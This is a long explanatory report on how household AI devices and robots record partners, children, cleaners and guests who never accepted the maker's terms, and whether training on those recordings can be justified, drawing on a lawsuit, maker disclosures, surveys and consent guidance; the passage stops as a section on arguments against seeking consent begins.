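# Training household AI on people who never agreed to be recorded

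## How household devices come to record people who never agreed

Household AI means a device or robot in a home that senses speech, images or movement and uses artificial intelligence to respond or act. Examples include smart speakers, indoor cameras, video doorbells and the humanoid robots that a few companies now offer for housework. One person normally sets up the device and accepts the maker's terms, but the device records whoever comes within range. Makers use some of those recordings to train AI models, so partners, children, guests and domestic workers can end up in training data without having seen or accepted the terms.

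An invented household helps distinguish the cases. The owner of a flat buys a smart speaker for the kitchen and registers it. The owner's partner never registered it but uses it every day. Their seven-year-old asks it for songs. A cleaner who comes once a week works in eight homes, including this one, and has no say over the devices in any of them. A friend comes to dinner on Saturday and does not notice the speaker.

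The owner is the registrant, the person who set up the device and accepted the maker's terms. The other four are bystanders, people the device records who did neither, whether they live in the home or visit. The partner, who talks to the speaker all day, is as much a bystander as the friend, who never does. This report is about training use, which means using recordings, transcripts, or labels made from them to build or improve a model. Training use is separate from answering a request, because the maker needs the child's words for only a few seconds to play a song but may keep them for years if it trains on them.

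### From the microphone to the training set

Amazon's assistant, Alexa, is a good example to follow because Amazon explains the process to customers at length and a lawsuit, Garner v. Amazon, put more of it on the public record.

The microphones in an Amazon Echo smart speaker stay on unless someone presses the button that cuts their power. The device holds a very short stretch of sound in temporary memory while its software checks for the acoustic pattern of the wake word (such as "Alexa") that starts a recording. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device sends no audio to Amazon's servers until the software finds a match or someone presses a button to start a request.

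When the software finds a match, a light comes on and the device begins to stream sound to Amazon. The stream includes a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. A more powerful program on the servers then checks the same audio for the wake word again, a step Amazon calls cloud verification. If that check fails, processing stops and the stream ends. Cloud verification can cut a mistaken recording short but cannot prevent one, because the sound has to leave the home before the second check can run.

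If the check succeeds, Amazon's software turns the speech into text, interprets the request, and closes the stream once it classifies the exchange as finished. Amazon keeps the recording and transcript in the history of the account that registered the device, where the owner can replay and delete them. The cleaner, whose voice may be on the recording, has no access to that history.

Human reviewers then receive some of the recordings, which Amazon describes as "an extremely small sample". In Amazon's example, Alexa mistakes a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston, and a reviewer notes the error. This note is a label, and engineers train the model on many labelled examples so that it makes the error less often, a method known as supervised learning. Training is the hardest step to reverse because, although an owner can delete a recording from Amazon's storage, Amazon "may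 continue to retain and use the systems trained on your data".

Some devices also produce a voiceprint, a numerical description of a voice that software can use to recognise the speaker. Amazon builds its version, the voice ID, from recordings of the person, stores it in the cloud, and deletes it if no device has recognised the voice for 18 months. Bystanders can have voiceprints too. Lorlie Tesoriero, a plaintiff in Garner, lived with an Alexa device that her husband had apparently bought and set up. She created a voice profile to help the device handle her accent better, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

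### Why developers want ordinary homes

People at home talk over a running tap, from the next room, and with their mouths full. Amazon says it trains on customers' recordings because Alexa has to cope with many accents, dialects and vocabularies, and with the acoustics of the rooms where people use it. If variety makes the data useful, bystanders are a large part of its value, because the child, the cleaner and the friend differ from the owner in age and in how they speak.

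A false wake is a recording that starts because the device wrongly detected its wake word. These recordings help engineers correct the error. Google states in its privacy hub for home devices that it uses transcripts of accidental recordings to reduce unintended activations for everyone. A manufacturer that deleted every false wake immediately would protect the people recorded, but it would lose some of the examples that help prevent more false wakes. Paid volunteers could supply some of these examples, but they are unlikely to cover every unusual name and television advert that triggers a speaker.

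Robot developers also want data on video and movement. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported results from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not been in before, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The gap shows how much data about people doing things can help a robot developer, but not that the data must come from customers' homes, let alone from people who never agreed to supply it.

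Developers can also get training data from outside their customers' homes. 1X (2026), which makes a household robot called NEO, announced a model that learns from a very large amount of internet video and then adjusts to data from robots. This weakens the claim that developers must learn from the people in their customers' homes, although the second stage still needs robot data. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) quotes what 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal about the company's position: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

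### Three routes into a recording

A bystander's voice or image can reach a maker by three routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

False wakes are the best-known way that household devices record people who never agreed. A friend at dinner mentions a cousin called Alex, and the smart speaker mistakes the name for "Alexa" and sends the next few seconds of conversation to Amazon, though nobody in the room wanted a recording. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Amazon has told customers since at least 2019 that it retains audio from false wakes in the same way as other recordings.

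Incidental capture happens while the device is working as intended. For example, an owner says the wake word and asks for a timer while a cleaner nearby is on the phone to her doctor, and the recording includes the cleaner's call in the background. Amazon says it designs its devices to send as little background noise as possible, but an open microphone can still pick up anyone within earshot.

The third route is continuous sensing, in which the device monitors a room without waiting for a wake word. Google's Nest cameras, for example, process sound and video whenever they are on to identify activity, and subscribers can have the footage stored for a set period, such as 30 or 60 days. In some regions, owners can also turn on alerts that distinguish familiar faces from unknown ones. To flag a guest as unfamiliar, the software has to analyse the guest's face. Google warns owners that, depending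 on where they live, they may need visitors' consent for this, which leaves the owner to ask for it.

Voice assistants are also coming to rely less on wake words. Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, turns on Follow Up Mode when a customer joins. After answering, the device keeps listening for another request without needing the wake word again. Amazon concedes that the software can misjudge whether speech is meant for Alexa, for instance when someone asks it a question and then turns to talk to another person in the room. On some Echo devices with screens, a person can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera detects them facing the screen. Gemini Live, Google's mode for longer conversations, keeps the microphone active for anyone in the home, including children and guests, until there is a short silence or someone ends the conversation. Google asks owners to make sure that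 other people in the home know this.

Some recordings of bystanders fit none of these routes. When the seven-year-old asks for a song, the request is deliberate and the device is working correctly. But the child never accepted any terms, so the question of whether recordings should be used for training also applies to requests that bystanders make on purpose.

### How often false wakes happen, and what the rate leaves out

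The most useful public figures on false wakes come from the Garner order of 31 March 2026, in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let several wiretap claims over such recordings go forward. An Alexa device makes roughly 2.4 million decisions a month about whether it has heard the wake word. That is a little under one decision a second, day and night. About one in a million is a false wake:

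2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month

The plaintiffs had pointed to evidence of an average of one to three false wakes a month, a range that includes 2.4. The court also put false wakes at about one in every 100 recordings. At that rate, a device with 2.4 false wakes a month makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day. One false wake a month would imply 100 recordings, and three would imply 300. These figures are consistent, but they may all come from the same internal Amazon data, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

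Even a low rate of false wakes produces a large total across many devices. Ten million devices with 2.4 false wakes each per month would produce 24 million a month among about 2.4 billion recordings, or 288 million false wakes a year. The plaintiffs cited evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's launch, and ten million devices would reach that order of magnitude within a year.

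Whether false wakes count as rare depends on the denominator. Inside the company, Amazon called them "exceedingly rare", which is fair for one decision in a million. It declined to tell the public that they were "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one. For someone assembling a training set, the relevant rate is per recording. Before any filtering, about one recording in 100 is there by mistake. Few of those reach a human reviewer, and Amazon produced undisputed evidence that reviewers had heard none of the false wakes linked to the plaintiffs' accounts. That evidence has no bearing on training without human review.

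An average also doesn't show differences between homes. The court said that a household might have false wakes daily, or more often, if a member is named Alexa or drives a Lexus.

In 2020, two groups of researchers outside the companies, Dubois and colleagues and Schönherr and colleagues, separately played television programmes and other recorded speech to commercial smart speakers and looked for activations that no wake word had caused. They tested an earlier generation of devices, and they measured an hourly rate under constant speech. The Garner figure is a monthly average from ordinary use, which includes hours when people are asleep or out of the room. The two figures can therefore differ widely and both be right.

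At the Garner rate, a speaker would falsely wake in the cleaner's presence about once every two months. This assumes that each of her eight homes has one speaker, that she spends three hours a week in each, and that false wakes fall evenly over 16 waking hours a day. She is then present for about 12 of the 480 waking hours a month in each home, or 2.5%, which gives 0.06 false wakes per home and about 0.5 across all eight. Some of those would record a radio and not her voice.

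Even if Amazon eliminated false wakes, about 238 of the example household's 240 monthly recordings would remain, because somebody made them deliberately. If a bystander is audible in the background of just over 1% of those, incidental capture produces as many recordings of bystanders as false wakes did. At 5%, it produces about 12 a month, five times as many as false wakes did. No published figure gives the true share, but 5% does not seem high for a kitchen that a couple and a child use every evening. Eliminating false wakes would also make no difference to a camera or to a robot that senses the room continuously, since neither depends on a wake word.

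Better wake-word detection is still worthwhile because false wakes record, without warning, speech that nobody meant for a machine. But a maker that reports a falling false-wake rate has described only one of the ways bystanders end up in its data.

### What makers say about training use

Whether these recordings train a model depends first on the maker's default settings, because many owners won't change them. Google describes its defaults in the privacy hub and in *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Apple covers Siri in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026) and *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (October 2026). TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's answers to customers about the NEO robot.

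| Product | What the maker does by default | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa and Alexa+ | Amazon trains models on customers' interactions with Alexa | Manage the use of voice recordings; have recordings and transcripts deleted after 3 or 18 months; or save no recordings, in which case Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days |
| Gemini for Home | Google saves activity for 18 months and uses it to train generative models | Turn off the Home History setting, after which Google keeps activity for up to 24 hours |
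| Siri | Apple does not store audio, but keeps transcripts for up to two years and may use them to fine-tune models | Opt in to storage of audio; turn Siri off |
| NEO | 1X uses data from "real world tasks" to improve the robot, as quoted by TechRadar | Opt out |

Apple and Google protect audio more than text. Apple stores audio only if the owner opts in, and then lets only its own employees listen to it. Google likewise asks for separate consent before it uses audio or video to improve its models. A transcript removes the sound of a cleaner's voice but can keep what she said, which is the sensitive part if she was telling a doctor about her symptoms.

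Google goes further for visitors, stating that it does not train its AI models on the recordings or transcripts of an "unidentified guest", although it stores the transcripts for a time to deal with technical faults. Google identifies people with Voice Match, its voiceprint feature. The rule therefore covers a friend who asks the smart speaker for a song, and should also cover a partner who has never enrolled. Once the partner enrols, their requests go into their own Google account, where saving is on by default for adults. Google locks saving off for identified children below the age of consent. These protections depend on the software telling voices apart. If it mistook a child's voice for a parent's, the request would presumably go into the parent's history.

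The guest rule covers the guest's own "interactions" with the assistant, but it leaves two cases open. In the first, the owner asks a question while the guest is talking in the background. The interaction is the owner's, and Google does not explain what happens to the guest's words. In the second, a guest's voice wakes the assistant by accident. Google uses transcripts of accidental activations to reduce such errors, and it does not say whether the guest rule excludes these transcripts. A product team copying the rule would have to settle both cases, and the first matters more because deliberate requests far outnumber false wakes.

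Amazon's explanation of its training doesn't distinguish between the owner's voice and anyone else's. It refers to customers' interactions, and the settings that limit how Amazon uses them are in the owner's account. The partner can ask the owner to change those settings, but the cleaner would have to ask eight owners.

Apple usually asks owners whether they will share Siri recordings while they are setting up a phone or computer, according to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*. If Siri is on, the answer carries over to any new connected device the owner sets up with that iPhone or iPad. An owner who agreed with a private phone in mind may later put a speaker in the kitchen under the same choice, unless they remember to change it. Apple files the recordings under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the owner's account. This makes it harder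 to trace a stored recording to a household, but it would also make it harder to find a friend's voice if the friend asked Apple to remove it.

When a home moves to Google's Gemini, the owner acknowledges a set of disclosures, and that acknowledgement applies to all current and future users in the home. Google advises the owner to discuss the disclosures with the household, "including kids and guests", but the process includes no check that this happens.

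### Robots and speakers that need no wake word

A humanoid robot brings continuous sensing into every room it can walk to. 1X's *NEO* lists four microphones, two wide-angle cameras and a memory that stores information to personalise the robot's responses. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025), which introduces the model that moves the robot, reports that training uses failures as well as successes, and that a language model infers what people want from their voices and the context of the conversation. If a robot learns from a failed attempt to clear the table, footage of that attempt is useful for training regardless of who was sitting there.

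If NEO does not know a chore, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely, and the robot learns from the session. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that the first buyers would have to accept that employees could see into their homes through the robot's cameras, which 1X said was to collect training data. According to Unpublished, the employee cannot take control without the owner's approval, the owner can mark rooms as off limits, 1X can blur people in the picture, and rings on the robot's head change colour during a session. Only the rings alert bystanders to a session, and only if they know what the colour means.

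1X's use of the recordings is harder to establish. The company tells customers they can opt out of helping to improve NEO, while Børnich has spoken of a "social contract" that buyers accept with their purchase. These could both be true if the opt-out covers training but not remote viewing. 1X's public legal documents from the launch do not settle the point. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, payments, marketing and job applications, and does not mention the robot's cameras or microphones. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) rely on that policy and leave the terms of sale until purchase. Buyers can read those terms then and recover the deposit by cancelling within 14 days of the invitation to order, but the cleaner and the child get no similar chance to read the terms and decline.

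OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may also release a household speaker. The company has announced that it is building a device with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, but the details so far come from press reports. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a "human-like" speaker without a screen that would control appliances and respond to messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* describes a portable, battery-powered device with a camera and other sensors that monitor its surroundings. The reported price has risen from $200–300 early in 2026 to $300–400 in New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use*, with a launch expected in 2027.

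OpenAI told employees that the speaker would observe its users and suggest things to do, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). To make that suggestion on a Saturday night, the device would have to observe the evening, including the friend at the table, before anyone asked it for anything.

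## Finding out what partners, guests, workers and children expect

An owner's settings show what the owner agreed to, or at least never changed, but not what the cleaner or the dinner guest would accept. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed more than two thousand people about this since 2017, and much of their work draws on a theory called contextual integrity.

### One remark at dinner

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

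Suppose a host offers a friend wine and the friend replies, "Not for me, I've just started antidepressants." The smart speaker records the reply because the host has just asked it to set a timer.

| Parameter | The remark as an answer to the host | The remark as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The friend | The speaker, through the owner's account |
| Recipient | The host and others at the table | The maker's software and engineers, and perhaps a human reviewer |
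| Subject | The friend | The friend |
| Type of information | A spoken remark about health | A recording of the remark, a transcript, or a label made from either |
| Terms of transmission | Told in confidence and heard once | Kept and reused under terms the host accepted, and hard to withdraw after training |

Only the subject is the same in both columns. The friend chose to tell the host, and the norms of friendship limit what the host may do with the news. Those norms don't justify a company keeping the remark to improve a product. The columns differ less when the seven-year-old asks for a song, because the child wants the smart speaker to hear and training mainly changes the terms on which the request is used.

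Under Nissenbaum's method, a flow of information that breaks existing norms can still be acceptable, depending on its moral and political consequences, including its effect on who holds power over whom. A maker could argue, for example, that recordings of many voices make the smart speaker work better for people with unusual accents. But the maker first has to know what the norms are, and that takes evidence from the people concerned.

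### What 761 people in the United States would accept

Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, surveyed 761 US adults using vignettes, short invented situations whose details the researchers vary systematically. Each participant imagined being either the owner of a device or a bystander in one of four situations: domestic work in an employer's home, a shared rental, an overnight stay with a friend, or an Airbnb. The device was a camera, a smart speaker, or a door lock without a camera, and it was in a common space. The owner had said nothing about it, mentioned it, or explained what it did with data.

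Those details stayed fixed for each participant, while the researchers varied the format of the bystander's data (video, audio, or a log of when and how the person used the device), who received it, and for what purpose. Participants rated how acceptable each combination was on a five-point scale, which produced 33,674 ratings.

Recipient and purpose had the largest effects. The table shows how each change affected the odds of a more favourable rating. The last column illustrates the effect on someone who had an even chance of accepting the original case.

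| Change in the vignette | Change in odds | A 50% chance of acceptance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient, instead of the device's owner** | | |
| The maker's employees | −59% | 29% |
| A government body | −59% | 29% |
| Another company's employees | −77% | 19% |
| The owner's friends, family or neighbours | −82% | 15% |
| **Purpose, instead of keeping people in the home safe** | | |
| Investigating a crime | +77% | 64% |
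| Troubleshooting or improving the device | −50% | 33% |
| Enforcing house rules | −68% | 24% |
| Sharing a memory | −75% | 20% |
| Recommending products or services | −79% | 17% |
| Monitoring work | −82% | 15% |
| **Device, instead of a camera** | | |
| Smart speaker | −43% | 36% |
| Door lock | +75% | 64% |

Training is closest to the row on improving the device, with the maker's employees as the recipient. Multiplying the effects of that purpose and that recipient would lower a 50% chance to about 17%. That is too pessimistic, because many participants who objected to sharing with the maker's employees in general made an exception for troubleshooting. People seem to judge recipient and purpose together, and it makes sense to them that a manufacturer would fix its own product.

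How far these ratings should reassure a maker depends on how they are averaged. Averaged across all devices, people playing bystanders found it acceptable for the maker's employees to receive their data to troubleshoot or improve the device. Averaged across all recipients, the same purpose was acceptable only for door locks, and only in some situations. Neither average shows how people rated the specific case of a maker improving a smart speaker. Participants may also have pictured an engineer fixing the device in the room rather than a model the company will sell to millions of other homes.

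Frik and colleagues did not test why speakers scored below cameras and locks. The format of the data doesn't explain it, since participants rated audio and video about equally. In written answers about what control bystanders should have, 21% of participants with a speaker wanted to limit what it collected, compared with 10% for locks and 7% for cameras, because they did not want it to record private conversations. A lock without a camera can't record them, but many cameras can, so the gap between speakers and cameras is harder to explain. Perhaps people expect a camera to record and can see a reason for it, such as catching a burglar, but expect a speaker to answer a question without keeping the recording. Participants did not find speakers worse in every respect. More of them wanted owners or makers to disclose a camera (29%) than a speaker (15%).

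Telling bystanders about the device made no significant difference on its own to whether participants accepted the sharing. Each participant saw only one level of disclosure, so the survey could have missed a small effect. Disclosure was still the control that participants asked for most often (21%), ahead of ways to opt out (17%). Makers that rely on owners to warn their guests, as Google does, can't assume that guests who know about a device accept everything that happens to the recording.

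Owners and bystanders did not differ significantly in their ratings of the vignettes. They did differ when the researchers asked them directly about sharing, storage and control:

| View | People playing owners | People playing bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Owners may share bystanders' data | 44% | 25% |
| Acceptable to keep the data until the bystander asks for deletion | 49% | 39% |
| Acceptable to keep the data indefinitely | 10% | 5% |
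| Bystanders need no privacy controls | 12% | 6% |

Owners' answers therefore indicate fairly well which uses people dislike most, but they overstate how much sharing and storage bystanders will accept. The low acceptance of indefinite storage is a problem for training, because deleting a recording does not undo the training already done on it.

### The same people at home and as visitors

In *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything*, Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States about smart devices in their own homes and in homes they visited. About 96% had smart devices at home and 97% had encountered them in other people's homes, though the most common devices were televisions and games consoles.

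Participants were generally more concerned about devices in their own homes than in other people's, but video cameras, especially ones they had not known about, worried them more in other people's homes. Makers should be careful about treating the general result as permission from visitors. A guest may worry less simply because less is at stake in a few hours near a speaker than in the years a partner spends near it.

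Despres and colleagues also found that women and non-binary participants had less control than men over the setup of devices and their privacy settings, even when they used the device most. The partner in the example household could easily be in this position. Participants in Mexico were more likely than those in other countries to be comfortable with the devices, but also more likely to take precautions around them. The researchers offered the survey only in English and Spanish, which probably skewed the German sample.

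### What owners heard in their own recordings

In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) asked 116 owners about real recordings instead of the imagined ones used in vignettes. Their browser extension fetched recordings from each owner's Amazon or Google account and played up to five, chosen at random, without the researchers hearing them. The owners then said who was speaking and what the company should be able to do with each recording.

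Over a third of the recordings were mainly of someone else (32% of another household member and 4% of a guest). Children accounted for at least 7%. Bystanders in these homes regularly used the device, and most of their recorded speech came from requests they made on purpose.

More than 10% of the recordings in Malkin's study were unintentional, about ten times the share in the Garner case. The two figures come from different generations of devices, and Malkin's includes recordings that owners judged to be noise or television. The researchers had also removed recordings that the assistants flagged as mistakes, which would make their figure too low. A product team would do better to sample its own recordings than to rely on either number.

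Almost half the owners had not realised that the companies kept their recordings indefinitely. One wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording." Owners thought their own requests were mostly too dull to worry about, but they were more protective of other people's. Of those who wanted to delete at least one recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason and 7.7% gave a guest's. That is only about seven people and four people, so the pattern is plausible but the evidence for it is thin. Answers to a separate question lend it some support. Asked which recordings the assistant should screen out automatically, 15.5% of those surveyed named children, more than named financial or medical topics.

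Malkin and colleagues also asked owners about a use very close to training, and the answers are the best evidence in the makers' favour. Owners accepted use of the recording to improve the assistant's performance, functions or services in 74% of cases. They objected to a computer analysing it for quality control in 15% of cases and to a human doing so in 31%. Most understood "improve" to mean things like better models and better understanding of different voices, although four suspected that it meant advertising. But everyone who answered controlled a device and stood to benefit from a better one, and owners answered on behalf of any guests whose voices were recorded.

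Owners gave largely the same answers when the company would use only the transcript. The stricter protection that Apple and Google give to audio may therefore matter little to many owners. Frik's participants rated logs as more acceptable than audio, but a log of when someone used a speaker reveals much less than a transcript of what they said.

### Why silence isn't agreement

Interviews help explain why people who dislike a practice often do nothing about it. In 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them and 17 people who had decided against owning one (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). No user recorded doing anything to protect their privacy, and only one had ever deleted recordings. Yet several wanted controls the speakers lacked, such as an equivalent of a browser's private mode. Eleven had traded privacy for convenience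 or were willing to, often with resignation. One wished that we had privacy but said, "I guess I've come to understand" that losing it was part of life.

Some of the users Lau and colleagues studied had not set up the device themselves. One woman believed that her husband had better access to the speaker than she did, and she did not know about the mute button or the stored recordings. Two owners listened to other people's recordings. One checked how house sitters had used the speaker, and the other enjoyed hearing their children's old requests. Even before any question of training arose, owners were using the recordings in ways that the people recorded may never have imagined.

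For *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 10 residents of homes with smart speakers and 9 visitors in the United Kingdom, mostly students and young professionals. Both groups had similar worries about data use, constant monitoring and how little they could find out about what the device did. Living with a speaker did not give people a better understanding of it. Visitors wanted to respect the owner but weren't sure what they could politely do, and the researchers described the unwritten rules as a "smart speaker etiquette".

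People who used a speaker regularly also tended to call themselves its owners, even if they had not bought it and had no access to the account. If a survey asked "Do you own a smart speaker?", a partner in this position would probably answer yes and wrongly be counted as an owner instead of a bystander.

### People who can't easily object

A guest may say nothing about being recorded to avoid an awkward evening, and a cleaner may say nothing to keep a job. In *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, Saqib, He and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers published up to August 2024 and found that unequal power affected both how worried bystanders were and whether they felt able to say so.

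In several of the studies, domestic workers hesitated to ask about devices because they feared for their jobs. Nannies in the United States said some employers assumed they had agreed to a camera if they signed a contract or kept working after learning about it. Migrant domestic workers in the United Kingdom worried most about government surveillance, then about scams and harassment, and then about monitoring by employers. Complaining about a speaker can be much riskier for a worker whose right to stay in the country depends on the employer. In Jordan, women who wear the hijab were uneasy that cameras might film them without it.

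Tenants feared that landlords would use the data to treat them unfairly, including tenants in public housing who did not own the devices. Partners can face worse, because an abusive partner who controls the account can use the devices to monitor them. Some protections can backfire, such as a log of who has viewed the recordings, which could show an abuser that their partner has looked at them. Saqib and colleagues also cite research in Malawi on how household devices could reinforce men's control over their families.

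In one of Frik and colleagues' models, the odds of accepting a data flow were 166% higher in the domestic work situation than in shared housing. They suggest that the employer's power may explain part of this, since people in both roles may assume that an employer is entitled to set the rules. If so, the survey measured what people think workers have to put up with, and makers can't conclude from it that workers mind less or that agreement on those terms is valid.

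Owners and bystanders sometimes negotiate. Frik and colleagues describe a study in which Zhou and colleagues gave people playing the two roles a prototype tool for agreeing on settings. Participants often began with different views, but many were willing to compromise. In another study, short-term tenants preferred to settle privacy questions with the host while booking, when they could still go elsewhere. These conditions favour negotiation because both sides know about the device and the bystander has something to bargain with.

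People in ordinary homes often don't discuss recording with each other. Of the roughly 20 owners in Malkin's survey who had come across other people's recordings, four had discussed them with the person recorded, and three of those cases involved children. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research in which the person installing a device did not consult others in the home, and research in which partners and flatmates expected to be consulted. Saqib and colleagues report that negotiation tools are likely to work less well where trust is low or power is unequal. A negotiation feature would therefore help a guest or partner in a happy household more than a cleaner.

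### Who is missing from the research

The review lists 26 papers on relatives, partners and housemates, 23 on familiar guests, 12 on domestic workers who live elsewhere, nine on children and four on people in abusive or otherwise hostile homes, with some papers counted in more than one group. Even the work on domestic workers has a gap where it matters most for the example household, because researchers have generally not separated kinds of domestic work other than childcare. Saqib and colleagues point out that cleaners work in many homes and have less chance than nannies to build trust with each employer, but this is a reason to study cleaners rather than a finding about them.

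The samples are also geographically narrow. Of the 39 papers that named their recruitment countries, 29 recruited only in the Global North, including 17 that recruited only in the United States. Frik, Malkin and Lau all recruited in the United States, and Frik and Malkin used online platforms whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology. Only 47 of the 761 participants in Frik's survey had ever been a domestic worker in a smart home, and most of those who answered as domestic workers were imagining the job.

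Children are the hardest group to hear from. Malkin's evidence about them came from parents and other adults, who may dislike a company keeping recordings of a child's voice for reasons the child doesn't share, or may enjoy keeping the recordings themselves, as one of Lau's participants did. The nine papers in the review do not fully solve this, because some concern teenagers who object to monitoring by their parents, which is a different problem. Lau and colleagues cite a study of talking toys, which found that children often did not know the toys recorded them and found it scary when they learned. A seven-year-old who happily asks a speaker for songs may likewise not know that it records.

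What people say they want also differs from what they do. In Malkin's survey, 78% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the assistant offered it, but only about 8% had ever deleted a recording. The first figure is surely inflated, since approving of a hypothetical setting takes no effort. The second is a poor measure of indifference, because 56% did not know that a page for reviewing recordings existed. For most bystanders, this comparison can't be made because they have no account in which to make a choice.

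The largest gap is in what people were asked about training. Frik asked about improving "the performance of the device" and Malkin asked about improving the assistant. Neither asked bystanders whether a company may use their voices to build a model that other people will use, when the company may be unable to remove what the model learned from them. Malkin's participants answered in February 2019, when a better assistant mostly meant one that understood speech more reliably, so the 74% may not carry over to training generative models.

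### Questioning the people in a home

A product team that wants to fill these gaps has to recruit people who don't have accounts with it. Owners can help it reach partners and regular guests, but a cleaner whose employer passes on the invitation may feel obliged to take part and give positive answers. The team could recruit cleaners through worker organisations or agencies, pay them, interview them away from the employer's home in a language they speak well, and promise that the employer won't learn who took part or what they said. It should also interview partners separately, since it can't tell in advance who would be unsafe speaking in front of their partner.

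The questions should describe one flow at a time, with all five parameters filled in. For the remark about antidepressants, the team might ask the friend:

- What do you think happens to your words after the speaker has set the timer?
- The recording includes your voice. May the company use it to fix a fault in this speaker? May it use the recording to train a model for other customers?
- Would your answer change if the company kept only the text, if an employee listened, or if the company could not remove the effect of your words later?
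- If you asked your host to switch the speaker off, what would happen?

The team should ask about using recordings for repairs separately from using them to train a model for other customers, because people who accept the first may reject the second. The team should also ask whether people would feel able to request that the speaker be switched off, to measure how much power they have. If a cleaner says she would never dare ask, the team should give little weight to her claim that she doesn't mind the speaker.

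The seven-year-old needs a different interview, which must follow the legal rules on children's data. An interviewer could ask the child to draw where a request for a song goes after the song starts, explain in simple terms what really happens, and then ask who should be allowed to hear the request. The parents should answer their own questions elsewhere. The team should report the child's and parents' answers separately, and do the same for every other group. If 90 owners approve of a use and all 10 cleaners reject it, reporting only 90% approval would conceal that everyone in the study who never accepted the terms rejected the use.

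An outside reviewer can often tell when a maker surveyed only owners. Signs include recruiting through the maker's app or customer list, asking about "your device" and "your recordings", and having one person per household also answer for the children and guests. Asking respondents whether they own the device is unreliable, because residents without an account may call themselves owners. It is better to ask whether they could delete a recording of themselves without anyone else's help. If nearly all of them could, the maker has surveyed the people who control its devices.

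## Deciding whose agreement counts

Even if the product team surveyed guests and found that most would accept training use, it still wouldn't have any particular guest's permission. Consent matters because it changes what someone else is allowed to do. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party". The friend in the example household agreed to the dinner party but was never asked about training a model on the conversation.

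### What valid consent requires

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out the conditions for valid consent in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The board was interpreting European law, but its conditions also work as an ethical test elsewhere.

Before consenting, people must know who wants their data, which data, and why, and that they can change their mind later. They must also be able to refuse without suffering for it. If a company makes consent a non-negotiable part of its terms, the EDPB presumes that people did not give it freely. Consent must also cover a specific purpose, and European regulators say "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, so makers that describe training in similar words may face the same objection.

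Finally, people have to be able to withdraw consent without a penalty. In one of the EDPB's examples, a lifestyle app works less well after a user revokes its access to her phone's motion sensor. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data.

Philosophers add the more basic condition that a person must be capable of making the decision and understand what she is authorising (*Understanding, Communication, and Consent*).

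| Person | Knows about training use | Is free to refuse | Has agreed to this purpose | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Only after reading the terms | Yes, if the speaker works as well afterwards | Accepted all the terms at once | Can delete recordings, but not what a model learned from them |
| Partner | Knows about the speaker, perhaps not about training | Only by persuading the owner or keeping quiet in the kitchen | No | Only through the owner |
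| Seven-year-old | Too young to understand it | No | No | No |
| Cleaner | May have noticed the speaker | Only by risking her job | No | Would have to ask eight owners |
| Friend | No | Can't refuse something unknown | No | Doesn't know there is anything to withdraw |

Only the owner comes close to giving valid consent, and even that consent is weak. Solove cites a study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler in which making people click "I agree" beside a contract's terms increased readership by only 1%.

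The cleaner's case is harder than the friend's because telling her more wouldn't solve it. The EDPB doubts that employees can freely consent to monitoring at work, since they may fear the consequences of refusing. It allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, an employer may ask staff to appear in the background of a film if anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during the shoot. Although the speaker's maker doesn't employ the cleaner, she would be objecting to a device that her employer chose. To give her the same freedom as the office staff, her employer would have to offer to switch the speaker off while she works, and she would have to believe that accepting was safe.

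### Four arguments for not asking

One argument is that the owner can accept training use for everyone in the home, because owners may choose which devices run there and visitors accept their rules about shoes and smoking. The owner is also the one person the maker can easily reach, usually knows who is coming, and can warn them or switch the speaker off. Asking one person is much less intrusive than having a speaker question every visitor.

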